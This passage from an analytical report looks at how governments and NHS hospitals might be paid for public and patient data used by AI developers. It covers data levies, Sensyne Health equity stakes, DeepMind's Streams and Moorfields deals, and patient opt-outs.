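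The proposal is not law and has made little visible progress. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented within the committee and asked for a free exception with an opt-out for owners, according to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*. Consultation closed in February 2026, and a second paper, on who owns AI-generated work, was due the same month. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the paper had still not appeared in October and that the committee had gone quiet.

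In July 2026 the Delhi High Court weakened the legal case for payment when it refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. It took the preliminary view that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles was lawful under existing exceptions. According to Thyagarajan in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge reasoned that developing a language model would be uneconomic if it needed licences from many sources. A single compulsory licence would largely meet that objection. But if the preliminary view survives a full trial, parliament would have to make developers pay for training they can already do for free.

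### When the material is public data

India's licence would cover only works that a developer can already obtain lawfully, so a similar licence for public data would not give access to restricted records such as hospital files. The state does not need a levy to charge for those records, because it can refuse access until the developer agrees to a price. India seems to be treating such data separately. In October 2026 the government published a draft framework that relies on secure environments and privacy safeguards (*India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy*, Business Standard, 2026).

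A levy is therefore most relevant to data that the state has already published. There it would be a tax, which in Britain only Parliament could impose. It couldn't be compensation for infringement, because an open licence allows training and many official works have no copyright. A novelist may lose sales to a chatbot, but a benefits office loses nothing when a chatbot explains its rules correctly, so the better argument for a levy is that AI developers benefit from the data and should help maintain them. That suggests basing the levy on the cost of upkeep rather than on a share of AI revenue, which grows whether or not the data improve.

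Distributing the money would be easier than in India, since the recipients would be a few hundred public bodies rather than millions of authors. The state could divide the money in proportion to what each body spends on its data, so it would not need an attribution method.

The link between payment and use would still be weak. An agency that cleaned up its spreadsheets would earn no more than one that left them broken, unless the formula rewarded quality. The levy would also give the state no influence over how firms behave, because they would owe it whatever they did.

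A levy on revenue would make some firms pay for public data they had never used. The European Court of Justice ruled on a similar complaint in 2010, finding that countries could not charge copying levies indiscriminately on equipment bought for business use. A data levy could exempt developers who prove they used no public data, and the training-content summaries that EU law now requires for general-purpose models would help a little with that proof. But official text spreads across the web, as Majithia and Simperl saw with advice for veterans, so almost no developer that trains on web pages could qualify. A high revenue threshold is a cruder but more practical protection, because it would at least limit the unfair charges to firms that can afford them. A start-up that builds on a large developer's model might still pay part of the levy through higher prices.

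The government might also spend the levy on something other than data. Britain set up a Road Fund in 1920 to spend motoring taxes on roads, but by 1926 Winston Churchill, as chancellor, was taking money from it for general spending. A data levy would be easier to divert, because voters notice potholes sooner than out-of-date datasets. Parliament could require the government to publish each year what the levy raised and which datasets it paid for, though a later chancellor could still change the law.

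## Equity stakes

A state that owns shares in a developer can profit from public data without tracing sales or imposing a tax. The shares gain value if investors expect the company to do well, whichever product or dataset is responsible. They also lose value if the company fails for reasons unrelated to the data, as happened to the shares held by thirteen NHS trusts, which run hospitals in England, after they gave patient data to Sensyne Health.

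### Turning data into shares

The two sides have to agree on a price for access and a value for the company. The stake is then

stake = D ÷ (C + D)

where D is the agreed value of the data access and C is the company's value before the deal. If D is £2 million and C is £8 million, the hospital gets 20%. But if the company was really worth £4 million, the hospital has 20% of £6 million, and has sold £2 million of access for £1.2 million. The founders know much more about C than the hospital does, and have every reason to be optimistic. The hospital's best protection is to use the price that professional investors recently paid in cash.

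A listed company has a public share price, but the parties to a deal don't have to use it. Sensyne floated at 175p a share in 2018. In January 2021 it promised the Royal Wolverhampton trust 1,428,571 shares, according to Health Tech World's *Sensyne Health signs strategic agreement with Wolverhampton NHS* (2021). At 175p each, those shares would be worth £2.5 million. In December 2021 it promised Cambridge University Hospitals exactly three times as many, or £7.5 million worth at the same price. Within two months the shares were trading at 17p, which made Cambridge's worth about £730,000.

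The number of shares also had little to do with the amount of data. Wolverhampton's dataset covered 700,000 patients, while the Royal Devon and Exeter trust offered 1.2 million records for just over 1.5 million shares (Digital Health, 2021). At the flotation price, Wolverhampton's shares come to £3.57 a record and Exeter's to about £2.20. EY put the typical market value of a record at £21 to £192, but Sensyne was buying only non-exclusive access and was also offering royalties and some cash.

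### Ordinary shares, warrants and golden shares

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote, a part of any dividend, and a part of whatever remains after the company closes and pays its creditors. Under British law, most shareholder decisions need more than half of the votes cast, and the most important need 75%. A hospital with 2% of the shares can therefore rarely affect the result of a vote.

A warrant is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price before a certain date. If a hospital has a warrant for a million shares at £2 and the price rises to £5, it can make £3 million. If the price stays below £2, the warrant is worthless. The warrant gives the hospital no vote until it buys the shares, which would normally take £2 million in cash. Warrants suit a state that wants a share of a big success and is content with a modest fee otherwise.

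A golden share gives a government a veto over particular decisions, however little of the company it owns. Britain kept golden shares in several of the companies it privatised in the 1980s, and still has one in Rolls-Royce. A health service could use one to block the sale of a company that holds patient data. But the veto earns the government no money, and it makes the company less attractive to investors. It may also fail in a crisis, when lenders can take over the company's assets. An access agreement that ends if the company changes hands is simpler, provided it also covers models already trained on the data.

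### Dilution

Young companies raise money by issuing new shares, which reduces existing owners' percentage stakes. If new shares make up 20% of the company after each funding round, those owners keep 80% of their previous stake. After three rounds, a 2% stake falls to 2% × 0.8³, or about 1.02%.

The table follows a hospital that owns 20,000 shares in a hypothetical company whose value keeps rising.

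| | Total shares | Hospital's stake | Company's value | Value of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 2% | £10m | £200,000 |
| After round 1 | 1,250,000 | 1.6% | £20m | £320,000 |
| After round 2 | 1,562,500 | 1.28% | £60m | £768,000 |
| After round 3 | 1,953,125 | 1.02% | £200m | £2,048,000 |

The hospital's percentage halves but its shares become ten times as valuable, so dilution is not a loss in itself. To stay at 2%, the hospital would have to buy 2% of the new shares in every round, which would cost £1.12 million in total. Few hospitals could justify that when they need the money for patients.

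The hospital's percentage stake can also overstate what it would get in a sale. Venture investors usually buy preference shares, which give them their money back first. In this example, they have put in £56 million over the three rounds. If the company sold for £50 million, they could take all of it, leaving the hospital with nothing.

### What the trusts gave Sensyne, and what they got

Paul Drayson, a former science minister, founded Sensyne to analyse patient records and sell the results to drug companies. According to Covington (2018), Sensyne's law firm, the company raised £60 million when it joined AIM, London's market for smaller companies, in August 2018, at a valuation of about £225 million. The first trusts to sign were Oxford University Hospitals, Chelsea and Westminster, and South Warwickshire. George Eliot and Wye Valley followed, for a reported £2.5 million of shares plus royalties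 (Digital Health, 2019). The royalty rate was the 4% mentioned earlier. By late 2020, Sensyne Health (2020) also listed Milton Keynes, Somerset and Hampshire. Wolverhampton, Exeter, Great Ormond Street and Cambridge joined in 2021.

The agreements ran for five years and were not exclusive. Sensyne, later renamed Arcturis, had to submit a separate request for each dataset, stating its purpose and the likely benefit to patients, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Our agreement with Arcturis*. If the trust approved, its analysts extracted the records, removed identifying details and sent the data to the company. Sensyne therefore held copies, unlike a developer working in a secure environment. Cambridge maintains that data protection law did not apply to these copies. The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2022) argued that the records could still be linked to individuals, so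 the law did apply and the trusts were liable for any breach.

Cambridge was also due up to £350,000 a year, or £1.75 million over five years, for the computing and staff needed to prepare the data. It agreed not to sell its shares for two years. Those shares brought the trusts' combined stake to 16.2%, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Ethical application of AI aims to improve patient care and treatment*.

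### The rescue

Cambridge signed about a month after Sensyne put itself up for sale. Sensyne Health's *Publication of circular and notice of general meeting* (2022) reports that the company's advisers approached more than 100 possible buyers and investors and received no offers. Sensyne had revenue of £1 million in the six months to October 2021 and an operating loss of £21.5 million. By April 2022 it had £1.2 million in cash and would have become insolvent that month without new loans.

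The lenders could convert their loans into shares at 0.8p each. They also received warrants, and the rescue cut the exercise price of these from 10p to 0.8p. Once they had converted the loans already made and exercised the warrants, they would have 89% of the votes, or 95% if they lent the full £26 million. The trusts' 16.2% would shrink to about 1.6%, or 0.8% if the full amount was lent.

Rejecting the rescue would not have saved Sensyne's shareholders, because the lenders then had an option to take the company's main assets, including its agreements with the trusts, for £1 and responsibility for its debts. That option also needed a shareholder vote, but the lenders and their allies had enough shares and warrants to win it.

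The trusts had more power as suppliers of data than as shareholders. medConfidential believed the change of control allowed them to end their agreements and have the data deleted, and urged them to do so. But a trust that did this would have destroyed the value of a company it partly owned.

| | Share price | All trusts' shares (about 27 million) | Cambridge's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flotation, August 2018 | 175p | £47m | £7.5m |
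| Delisting proposed, 19 April 2022 | 1.24p | £334,000 | £53,000 |
| Rescue price | 0.8p | £216,000 | £34,000 |

Most of the trusts joined after the flotation, so the first row shows what their shares would have been worth at the flotation price. The April price comes from Alliance News' *Sensyne Health shares plummet as AIM delisting proposed* (2022). Sensyne left the stock market in June, so the trusts could no longer sell their shares there.

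Oxford's accounts for 2021–22 recorded a loss of £9.16 million on its shares, according to Fudzilla. Chelsea and Westminster lost about $6.5 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *2 UK hospitals lost nearly $18M when AI startup collapsed*. By April 2023 Chelsea and Westminster valued its remaining stake at £12,000 in its accounts. It then transferred the shares to its charity, CW+, for £1, according to the trust's *Annual report 2024/25*. It is unclear how many of the other trusts still own their shares.

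The company itself recovered under the name Arcturis. Oxford began a new three-year cancer data programme with it in 2024. In 2026 Arcturis agreed to merge with another health data company, Akrivia, in a £140 million deal, according to Sky News' *NHS patient data groups Arcturis and Akrivia agree £140m merger*. Even if Arcturis accounted for the whole £140 million and had issued no more shares after the first loans converted, Cambridge's original shares would be worth less than the £350,000 Sensyne had offered Cambridge for data preparation in a single year.

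### Was it Sensyne or equity?

Some of Sensyne's problems were specific to the company. City A.M.'s *Ex-Labour minister Drayson booted from company he founded* reported that the London Stock Exchange fined Sensyne £406,000 over £1 million in secret executive bonuses, and that Sensyne paid £380,000 to settle a claim by its former finance director. The collapse of the Woodford investment fund had also lowered the share price, according to the chairman's statement in Sensyne Health (2021). A better-run company might have survived without a rescue on these terms.

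Young companies often run out of money, and ordinary shareholders are then paid last. deCODE's shareholders lost their money when it went bankrupt in 2009. New investors bought the business and sold it to the drug company Amgen for $415 million in 2012. If Iceland had taken shares in 2000 and kept them, it would have received nothing from that sale.

The trusts' losses are also smaller than they look. They never paid cash for the shares, and because data are non-rival, they could still offer the same records to other companies. They could not have had £47 million in cash instead, since that would have used up most of what Sensyne raised at its flotation. They gave up a smaller fee, perhaps a few hundred thousand pounds each, and any saleable shares they could have sold earlier. The two-year restriction on sales was probably the worst term they accepted, and Cambridge was still bound by it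 when Sensyne left the market.

The main argument for equity is that start-ups can offer shares when they cannot afford a fee. A start-up with £1 million in the bank, for example, cannot sensibly spend £330,000 of it on CPRD's top licence. If the company succeeds, the public also gains, which may make commercial use of the data feel fairer. These advantages mostly disappear when a company can afford the fee.

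### Who should hold the shares

Equity gives a hospital a financial reason to approve requests for data. Cambridge owned 2.6% of Sensyne, so it stood to gain £260,000 from every £10 million added to the company's value, and its own staff decided which datasets Sensyne could have. There is no evidence that any trust approved an improper request because of its shares. Patients would still have reason to wonder whether one had, especially as shares also give a hospital a reason to refuse the company's competitors. A royalty creates a similar conflict but doesn't usually give the hospital a stake in the company's other business.

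Chelsea and Westminster passed the shares to its charity, but this only partly removes the conflict because the charity exists to support the same hospital. A national fund would separate approving access from holding shares more completely. The start-up would pay the hospital in cash for the cost of preparing the data, and the hospital's committee would decide on the request without being told about any shares. The fund would negotiate the stake, vote the shares, and choose when to sell them. It would divide the proceeds among all hospitals by a fixed formula, so that no hospital's share depended on how many requests it approved.

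A fund could also spread the risk. If one start-up in ten returns twenty times the value of its shares and the rest return nothing, a hospital with shares in one company has a 90% chance of getting nothing. A fund with shares in thirty such companies has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰), assuming the companies succeed or fail independently. The thirteen trusts lacked this protection because they all owned shares in the same company.

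Britain ran a similar fund during the pandemic. The Future Fund lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 young companies through loans designed to convert into shares. Many of those companies have since failed, which is normal for start-ups but could be hard to defend if the state had received its shares in exchange for access to patients' records. A national fund could also shift the conflict of interest to ministers. If the health department owned both HDRS and the fund, it could press HDRS to approve profitable requests. Giving the fund to the Treasury or the state-owned British Business Bank would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

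### Shares in the largest developers

In August 2025 the US government bought almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for 433 million shares at $20.47 each, about 17% below the market price. The money came from grants the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

The government also received a warrant for up to another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant works as a penalty for selling that business. A health service could take a similar warrant, usable only if a developer broke an access condition, such as a ban on transferring the trained model. This would deter a growing company, but not one whose shares were nearly worthless.

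The rest of the bargain would be hard to repeat with data. Intel had lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and needed the billions of dollars the government could offer. A leading AI developer has many other sources of capital and data. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. A dataset worth $73 million, the higher yearly estimate for Tempus's clinical records, would have bought about 0.015% of the company. A 1% stake would have required about $5 billion of data.

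A state also has little reason to take such a small stake as payment. A company of that size can pay $73 million in cash, and a state that wants shares can use the money to buy them if they are publicly traded. The state can then choose how many to buy, sell them at any time, and keep the purchase separate from its decision on access.

A state could instead ask for shares in a subsidiary set up to sell one product, such as a scan-reading model trained on NHS records. The data might then account for a fifth of the subsidiary's value rather than a tiny fraction of the parent's. But the parent could use internal charges to keep the subsidiary's profits close to zero, which is also a risk with a profit share. A state dealing with a large developer will therefore usually do better with a fee or a royalty on the product's sales than with shares.

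## Data in exchange for services: DeepMind and the Royal Free

A developer that has little cash or would rather not issue shares can let a hospital use its product for free or at a discount in exchange for data. In principle this is an efficient trade, because software and data both cost little to share and each side can get something useful.

The best-documented British example began in 2015, when the Royal Free, an NHS trust with three hospitals in London, started sending the records of about 1.6 million patients to Google's AI company DeepMind. In return, the trust got Streams, a phone app that warned doctors and nurses when a patient might have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often has no early symptoms.

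### The 2015 agreement

The Royal Free and Google UK signed an eight-page information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. Its purposes included kidney alerts and "detection, diagnosis and decision support" for a range of conditions and organs. Mrs Justice Heather Williams quotes them in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (2023), her High Court judgment in a patient's lawsuit.

The records identified patients and covered their admissions, test results, past diagnoses and some doctors' notes. The Royal Free sent DeepMind up to four years of history in one batch, then added new records through a live feed. It did not ask the patients for permission or tell them about the transfer.

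Powles and Hodson (2017) point out in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* that the agreement did not restrict the use of AI on the data. DeepMind could also anonymise records for research with ethics approval. In October 2015 it asked an NHS ethics committee to approve a project using machine learning to predict kidney injury, and the committee agreed two weeks later. DeepMind maintains that it dropped this project and used the records only for Streams. There is no evidence that it trained a model on them, but outsiders had no way to check.

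New Scientist revealed the scale of the transfer in April 2016. Google responded that the identifiable data could "never be used for research". medConfidential (2018) compared this assurance with DeepMind's 2015 application, which proposed to anonymise Royal Free records. The two could be consistent, because anonymised records are no longer identifiable, but few readers would have guessed from Google's response that the contract allowed any research.

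### A fixed rule, not AI

Streams applied a rule that the NHS had published for all hospitals, and did not use AI. The rule is based on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. It divides a patient's latest creatinine result by a baseline, which is the lowest result from the past week or, if there is none, the median from the past year. A ratio of 1.5 or more triggers an alert, and ratios of 2 and 3 mark more serious stages. A smaller rise within 48 hours can also trigger an alert. If a patient's baseline is 80 and today's result is 128, the ratio is 1.6 and the kidney team gets an alert.

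The rule therefore needs at most a year of results from a single blood test. DeepMind held far more because Streams also showed clinicians the patient's wider record, which they would otherwise have had to gather from several hospital systems. That is a reasonable feature, but it doesn't require a copy of every patient's history. Powles and Hodson suggest that DeepMind could have fetched the history only of patients who had the blood test. In 2016–17 the Royal Free told DeepMind to delete data from before about November 2014, and in 2019 it kept only data from 2018 onwards.

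### A free app with a hidden price

In November 2016, the two sides replaced the 2015 agreement with a five-year services agreement and a separate agreement on data processing. A Royal Free briefing note, *Key Q&A for media*, put the number of records at about 2 million and said DeepMind could only deliver them to clinicians. DeepMind would return or destroy the data by 2021 unless the parties extended the agreement. It could no longer train models on the records without new permission.

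The price was harder to discover. According to Business Insider's *The NHS refused to reveal how much it's paying Google's DeepMind*, the trust rejected a freedom of information request because the terms were commercially sensitive. The National Data Guardian (2017), the official adviser on patient confidentiality, released a summary of the agreements, but the Royal Free had blacked out parts of it for the same reason. BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) reported that DeepMind eventually published its NHS contracts with minor redactions, and that they showed it had worked largely for free. TechCrunch reported that the Royal Free would pay nothing for five years unless support cost more than £15,000 a month.

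On those terms the trust could have received up to £900,000 of free support, plus the app. The support works out at about 56p for each of the 1.6 million patients, whereas EY put the typical market value of a record at £21 or more. The comparison is unfair to DeepMind, though, because EY was valuing data that a company could exploit, and DeepMind could not exploit the trust's data after November 2016.

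DeepMind got a hospital in which to develop and test its first medical product. A non-binding memorandum from January 2016 called the Royal Free an "Anchor Partner" and a key site for future projects. Powles and Hodson found that the trust hoped for "reputational gain". The 2015 agreement looks like data in exchange for services because it gave the company broad rights that it might have used, while the 2016 version is closer to a free trial of hospital software.

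### The regulator, the auditors and the reviewers

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had breached four principles of the Data Protection Act, which covered fair and lawful use, holding no more data than necessary, respecting people's rights, and security. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) criticises the trust for not adequately telling patients that it would use their data in a test. The ICO also rejected the trust's main defence, that testing Streams was part of "direct care". Hospitals can presume that patients agree to the sharing of their records for their own treatment, but the ICO did not accept that this presumption covers testing a new app.

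DeepMind says the ICO misunderstood the tests. Clinicians compared the app's results with their own for only 200 to 300 patients, although the records of all 1.6 million were in the system. The smaller number matters less than DeepMind suggests, because holding someone's records counts as processing them under the Act.

The ICO ruled against the Royal Free, as data controller, and not against DeepMind. It imposed no fine. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* doubts that it could have, because the regulator would have had to show that substantial damage or distress was likely. The trust signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy, and commission an audit. Streams could continue while the trust did this.

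The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in May 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence. It reasoned that testing could count as direct care, but the National Data Guardian wrote to the ICO to disagree. Linklaters also recommended that the trust end the 2016 memorandum and that DeepMind accept a duty to warn the trust if its instructions broke the law, according to DeepMind (2018).

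Besides raising privacy concerns, Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind had so much discretion over the data that it was probably a joint controller, and that the NHS had handed over a valuable resource without discussing what it was worth. DeepMind and the Royal Free replied that the paper contained serious errors and misrepresented how hospitals use technology. The trust had already made the same case in a briefing note, citing the suppliers TPP, which processed the records of 26 million patients for family doctors, and Cerner, which worked for 22 hospital trusts.

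That is a good defence of the 2016 contract but not of the 2015 agreement, which let the company build diagnostic tools for almost any disease. DeepMind (2017) conceded that the 2015 agreement "could have been much more detailed". However, the ICO treated the Royal Free alone as responsible for controlling the data.

DeepMind had also appointed a panel of outside reviewers, with a budget of £50,000 a year and no duty of secrecy. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out twelve principles, including that the sources of data should "benefit appropriately" and that the company should not make excessive profits from the public sector. Lovett reported in *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* that the panel also questioned DeepMind's business model and its potential to become a monopoly. DeepMind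 answered that it was still working out how to charge, and told Computer Weekly that prices might depend partly on the benefits it delivered. The panel was unusually open for one appointed by the company it reviewed, but it could not compel DeepMind to do anything.

### Did Streams help patients?

Alistair Connell and colleagues published the main evaluation in 2019. They studied emergency patients with kidney injury at the Royal Free before and after Streams was launched. For comparison, they used Barnet Hospital, which belongs to the same trust but did not have Streams. The main measure was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 20% of its baseline by discharge.

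Streams brought no sudden improvement in recovery, survival, dialysis or length of stay. Recovery at the Royal Free improved gradually afterwards, but not significantly more than at Barnet. The clearest benefit was that staff missed 3.3% of cases, down from 12.4%. A companion paper estimated a saving of £2,123 per patient (95% confidence interval £222 to £4,024), before counting the cost of the technology.

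These results are for a new system of care that included a specialist response team, so they can't show what the app did alone. Several of the researchers were also paid advisers to DeepMind. Streams seems to have helped staff work faster and may have saved money, but nobody showed that it made patients healthier.

The benefits were also much smaller than DeepMind had advertised. DeepMind (2016) expected the finished app to free more than half a million staff hours a year at the Royal Free. After the launch in February 2017, DeepMind (2017) reported that some nurses thought they were saving up to two hours a day. If 50 people each saved two hours a day for 225 working days a year, they would save 22,500 hours, less than 5% of what DeepMind had expected.

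### Google takes over

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The review panel ended with the move. The partner hospitals had to agree to new contracts, which gave them a chance to leave. By September 2019 five trusts, including the Royal Free and Moorfields, had signed, and only Yeovil had not, according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*.

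The Royal Free stopped using Streams for kidney alerts in about November 2019, less than three years after its launch. It isn't clear why. By then the app had sent an estimated 52,000 alerts. Staff could still use it to look up records until Google began to shut it down. Telecare Aware's *Another Google termination* reported that the Royal Free was the last customer with a live contract. The trust had stopped using the app entirely by the end of January 2023. The app never got the AI features that DeepMind had planned for it.

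DeepMind did build an AI model for kidney injury, but trained it on the records of 703,782 American military veterans instead of Royal Free data. In 2019 it reported that the model could predict 56% of kidney injuries in hospital up to two days ahead, with two false alerts for every correct one. The veterans' records were DeepMind's next best source and were good enough for research, but they were less useful to a London hospital because about 94% of the veterans were men.

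### Why the patients' lawsuit failed

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. England has no general class action for privacy claims, so he used a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with "the same interest". The others don't need to sign up, but each must have a realistic claim.

The claim was for misuse of private information. To win, a person must show that they had a reasonable expectation that the information would stay private and that the intrusion was serious enough to matter. Both depend on what is in each record. Since the court could not examine 1.6 million records, Prismall's lawyers asked only for the minimum that every member of the group would be owed.

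The judges therefore had to consider the weakest possible claim in the group. The Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024) gives the example of someone who goes to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learns that it is only bruised, and shares this on social media. That person could not reasonably expect the visit to stay private, so the whole action failed. The High Court had dismissed it in May 2023 for similar reasons.

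A patient with a record of HIV treatment would have a strong claim, but a representative action has to ignore that record because most members of the group have no such record. Prismall had earlier brought a claim under data protection law, but he withdrew it after the Supreme Court rejected a similar action against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users.

Neither court decided that the transfer was lawful. The Court of Appeal stressed that individual patients might still sue and win within the time limit, which is usually six years. The transfers at issue ended in September 2017, so most of these claims are probably too late. Even a claim brought in time would rarely be worthwhile, because the legal fees would far exceed the likely damages. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) predicts few, if any, further representative actions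 of this type.

Patients can't normally enforce the contract either, because they are not parties to it. They can complain to the ICO or hope that the hospital holds the company to its promises, but in this case the hospital itself had broken the law.

### Moorfields, where DeepMind did train models

DeepMind's agreement with Moorfields Eye Hospital, also in London, was a real exchange of data for AI. It began in July 2015, when a Moorfields eye doctor asked whether machine learning could diagnose two common causes of blindness. The hospital supplied about one million anonymised eye scans for research. DeepMind and Moorfields announced the project, obtained research approval, and published their plan.

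The results appeared in Nature Medicine in 2018. DeepMind trained one network to map the tissues in a scan and a second, using 14,884 scans, to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. On 997 new patients, the system's recommendation was wrong 5.5% of the time. The best two of eight human experts were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time when they saw only the scans. When the experts also saw the patient's notes and a photograph of the eye, five of the eight did about as well as the system.

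The model's accuracy also depended on the scanner. On images from a different manufacturer's machine, the error rate was 46.6%, but it fell to 3.4% after DeepMind retrained the tissue-mapping network with a small number of new examples. A hospital with a free copy of the model might therefore still need the developer's help whenever it bought a new scanner.

DeepMind kept the algorithms. If trials went well and regulators approved a product, Moorfields could use it free at all 30 of its sites for an initial five years. No such product appears to have reached Moorfields' clinics.

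DeepMind cleaned and labelled Moorfields' archive of scans, and the hospital kept the improved version. By 2018 its researchers were using it in nine other studies. DeepMind told its reviewers that an improved dataset was one way to return value, along with free or discounted products, direct payments and a share of revenue. The dataset has probably been worth more to Moorfields than the free product, because it didn't depend on DeepMind's later plans.

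### What a free product is worth

A developer can make a free product look more generous than it is. Suppose it offers a hospital five years of scan-reading software with a list price of £200,000 a year. The developer will announce this as a £1 million offer. But if the hospital could buy a rival product that does the same job for £60,000 a year, it saves only £300,000. If the software also has only a one-in-four chance of reaching the clinic, the offer is worth about £75,000, and the hospital should prefer £100,000 in cash.

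A discount is even easier to inflate, because the developer sets the full price. As with secret deals, the next hospital to negotiate has no earlier price to cite.

Free software can also make a hospital dependent on its supplier. By the end of the free period, staff know the product and the hospital has connected it to other systems. If switching to a rival would cost £100,000, the supplier can charge up to £100,000 more than the rival before the hospital would save money by switching. Competitors may be deterred even before the free period ends. Powles and Hodson heard that start-ups were already reluctant to enter areas where DeepMind was working.

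The benefit also tends to go to one hospital, although other parts of the NHS may have helped create the data. Some of the Royal Free's records came from blood tests that family doctors had sent to its laboratory, and many of the patients tested may never have been seen by a doctor who had access to Streams.

Payment in kind works best when the product already exists, the hospital would have bought it anyway, and other suppliers sell something similar. The hospital then saves money it would have spent and can switch suppliers. Neither DeepMind deal met all three conditions, because both products were still in development when DeepMind received the data.

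### A better contract

The Streams contract should have limited DeepMind to kidney alerts from the start and explicitly barred it from training models without a new, published agreement. It should also have limited the data to what the alerts needed. That would have meant creatinine results from the past year, with the rest of a patient's record available only when a clinician opened it.

The Royal Free could have made the price visible by having DeepMind issue a normal bill each month and cancel it with a credit for what the trust provided. If the monthly bill was £15,000, the public would have known roughly what the deal was worth. The credit would also have given the trust a simple remedy if Google withdrew Streams early, because Google would have owed the unused part in cash. With 20 months left, that would have been £300,000. The trust would also have needed reasonable notice, its data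 in a standard format, and a right to leave if the company changed hands.

The risk for Moorfields was that no product would appear, so it needed a different protection. Its contract could have required DeepMind to offer a working product by a set date, perhaps five years after the research ended, or pay a fixed sum. Alternatively, the contract could have given Moorfields a licence to the model weights and the right to let another company finish the work. Powles and Hodson suggest that the whole NHS should get any resulting product free or at a discount, or take a stake in it.

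DeepMind might have refused some of these terms, or offered less in return. A fixed payment would have been a real cost to a company that expected most of its research to produce no product. But the hospitals had the most bargaining power before they sent the data. A developer that is confident in its product should also be willing to promise the hospitals something in case the product never arrives.

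## Public consent and opt-outs

Nobody asked the Royal Free's patients about the DeepMind deal, so they had no chance to object before their records left the hospital. People in England who hear of such plans can keep their records out of much medical research, and more than three million have done so. Because patients can withdraw their records, the terms a health service agrees with companies that pay for access may affect how many records it can offer.

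Losing records to opt-outs does little harm in itself. If opt-outs rose from today's 5.7% to 10%, a dataset would lose about 5% of its remaining records, and a model's avoidable error would rise by only 1.4%, using the earlier exponent of 0.3. Opt-outs do more harm if the people who leave differ from those who stay, or if a wave of opt-outs leads ministers to abandon a dataset, which has happened twice.

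### How the national data opt-out works

According to NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out*, the opt-out covers the use of "confidential patient information" for research and planning. This is information about someone's health or care that could identify them. A patient can opt out through the NHS App, online, by phone or by post. The NHS records the choice against the patient's NHS number and keeps it, even after death, unless the patient changes it. Opting out does not affect the patient's own treatment.

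The opt-out applies mainly to projects that rely on section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which lets approved projects use confidential records without asking each patient. Before a hospital sends records to such a project, it must remove the entire record of everyone who has opted out. The opt-out does not apply if the patient has agreed to that study, the law requires the disclosure, or the data help control an infectious disease. The national cancer registry is also exempt.

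The opt-out does not cover data that meet the ICO's standard for anonymisation. It is less clear whether it covers de-identified data that still contain a separate record for each patient, which developers usually need to train health models. In February 2026 officials told a public panel that this depended on the ICO's guidance, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026). Many de-identified research datasets already leave out people who have opted out. HDRS plans to start with de-identified data, so the answer could determine whether opting out has any effect there. The health department is still revising the rules.

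Opting out also has no effect on data that an organisation has already received. A developer that trained a model on patient records last year can keep the weights even if those patients opt out now.

Patients can separately ask their family doctor not to release their record for anything beyond their care, which the NHS calls a type 1 opt-out. About 3.3% had done this by March 2025, according to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026).

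### Two abandoned plans

The government introduced care.data in 2013 to collect family doctors' records and link them to hospital records. Patients could opt out, but the NHS explained the scheme in generic leaflets that most people reportedly never saw. People were also angry that profit-making companies had already received patient-level hospital records. By the first official count, in 2016, about 1.2 million people had the opt-out that later became the national one, and there were nearly 1.5 million type 1 opt-outs. The government cancelled the scheme that year.

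*National data opt out programme* (Lewis and Hardelid, 2020) contrasts care.data with an earlier scheme in Salford, which also combined records from hospitals and family doctors. Salford sent every patient a letter about the scheme and the right to opt out, and fewer than 0.2% of nearly 250,000 people opted out. The comparison is suggestive, but Salford's scheme was local, and some of the care.data opt-outs may have been doctors' decisions rather than patients'.

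In May 2021 the government tried again with a national database of family doctors' records. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,339,862 new national opt-outs in the month to the end of June, which raised the rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. Many of these people may have chosen the wrong opt-out. A type 1 opt-out would have kept their records inside the practice, but the type 1 rate rose only from 2.59% in 2016 to 3.3%, according to medConfidential, which blames the NHS for clearly signposting only the national opt-out. NHS Digital postponed the plan again as opt-outs grew (Kelly, *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*), and it never went ahead.

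### Palantir and the 60,000

The current dispute is about a different kind of contract, in which the NHS pays Palantir, an American data analysis firm, to run services and does not sell it data to train models. A group of companies led by Palantir won this contract, for the NHS's Federated Data Platform, in November 2023. The software connects records held in separate systems so that hospitals can schedule operations and manage waiting lists (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*).

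Critics question whether Palantir's values and other business fit with the NHS, and whether the NHS could easily switch supplier. NHS England has until December 2026 to tell the companies if it will not extend the contract beyond March 2027. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people filed formal objections under data protection law in September.

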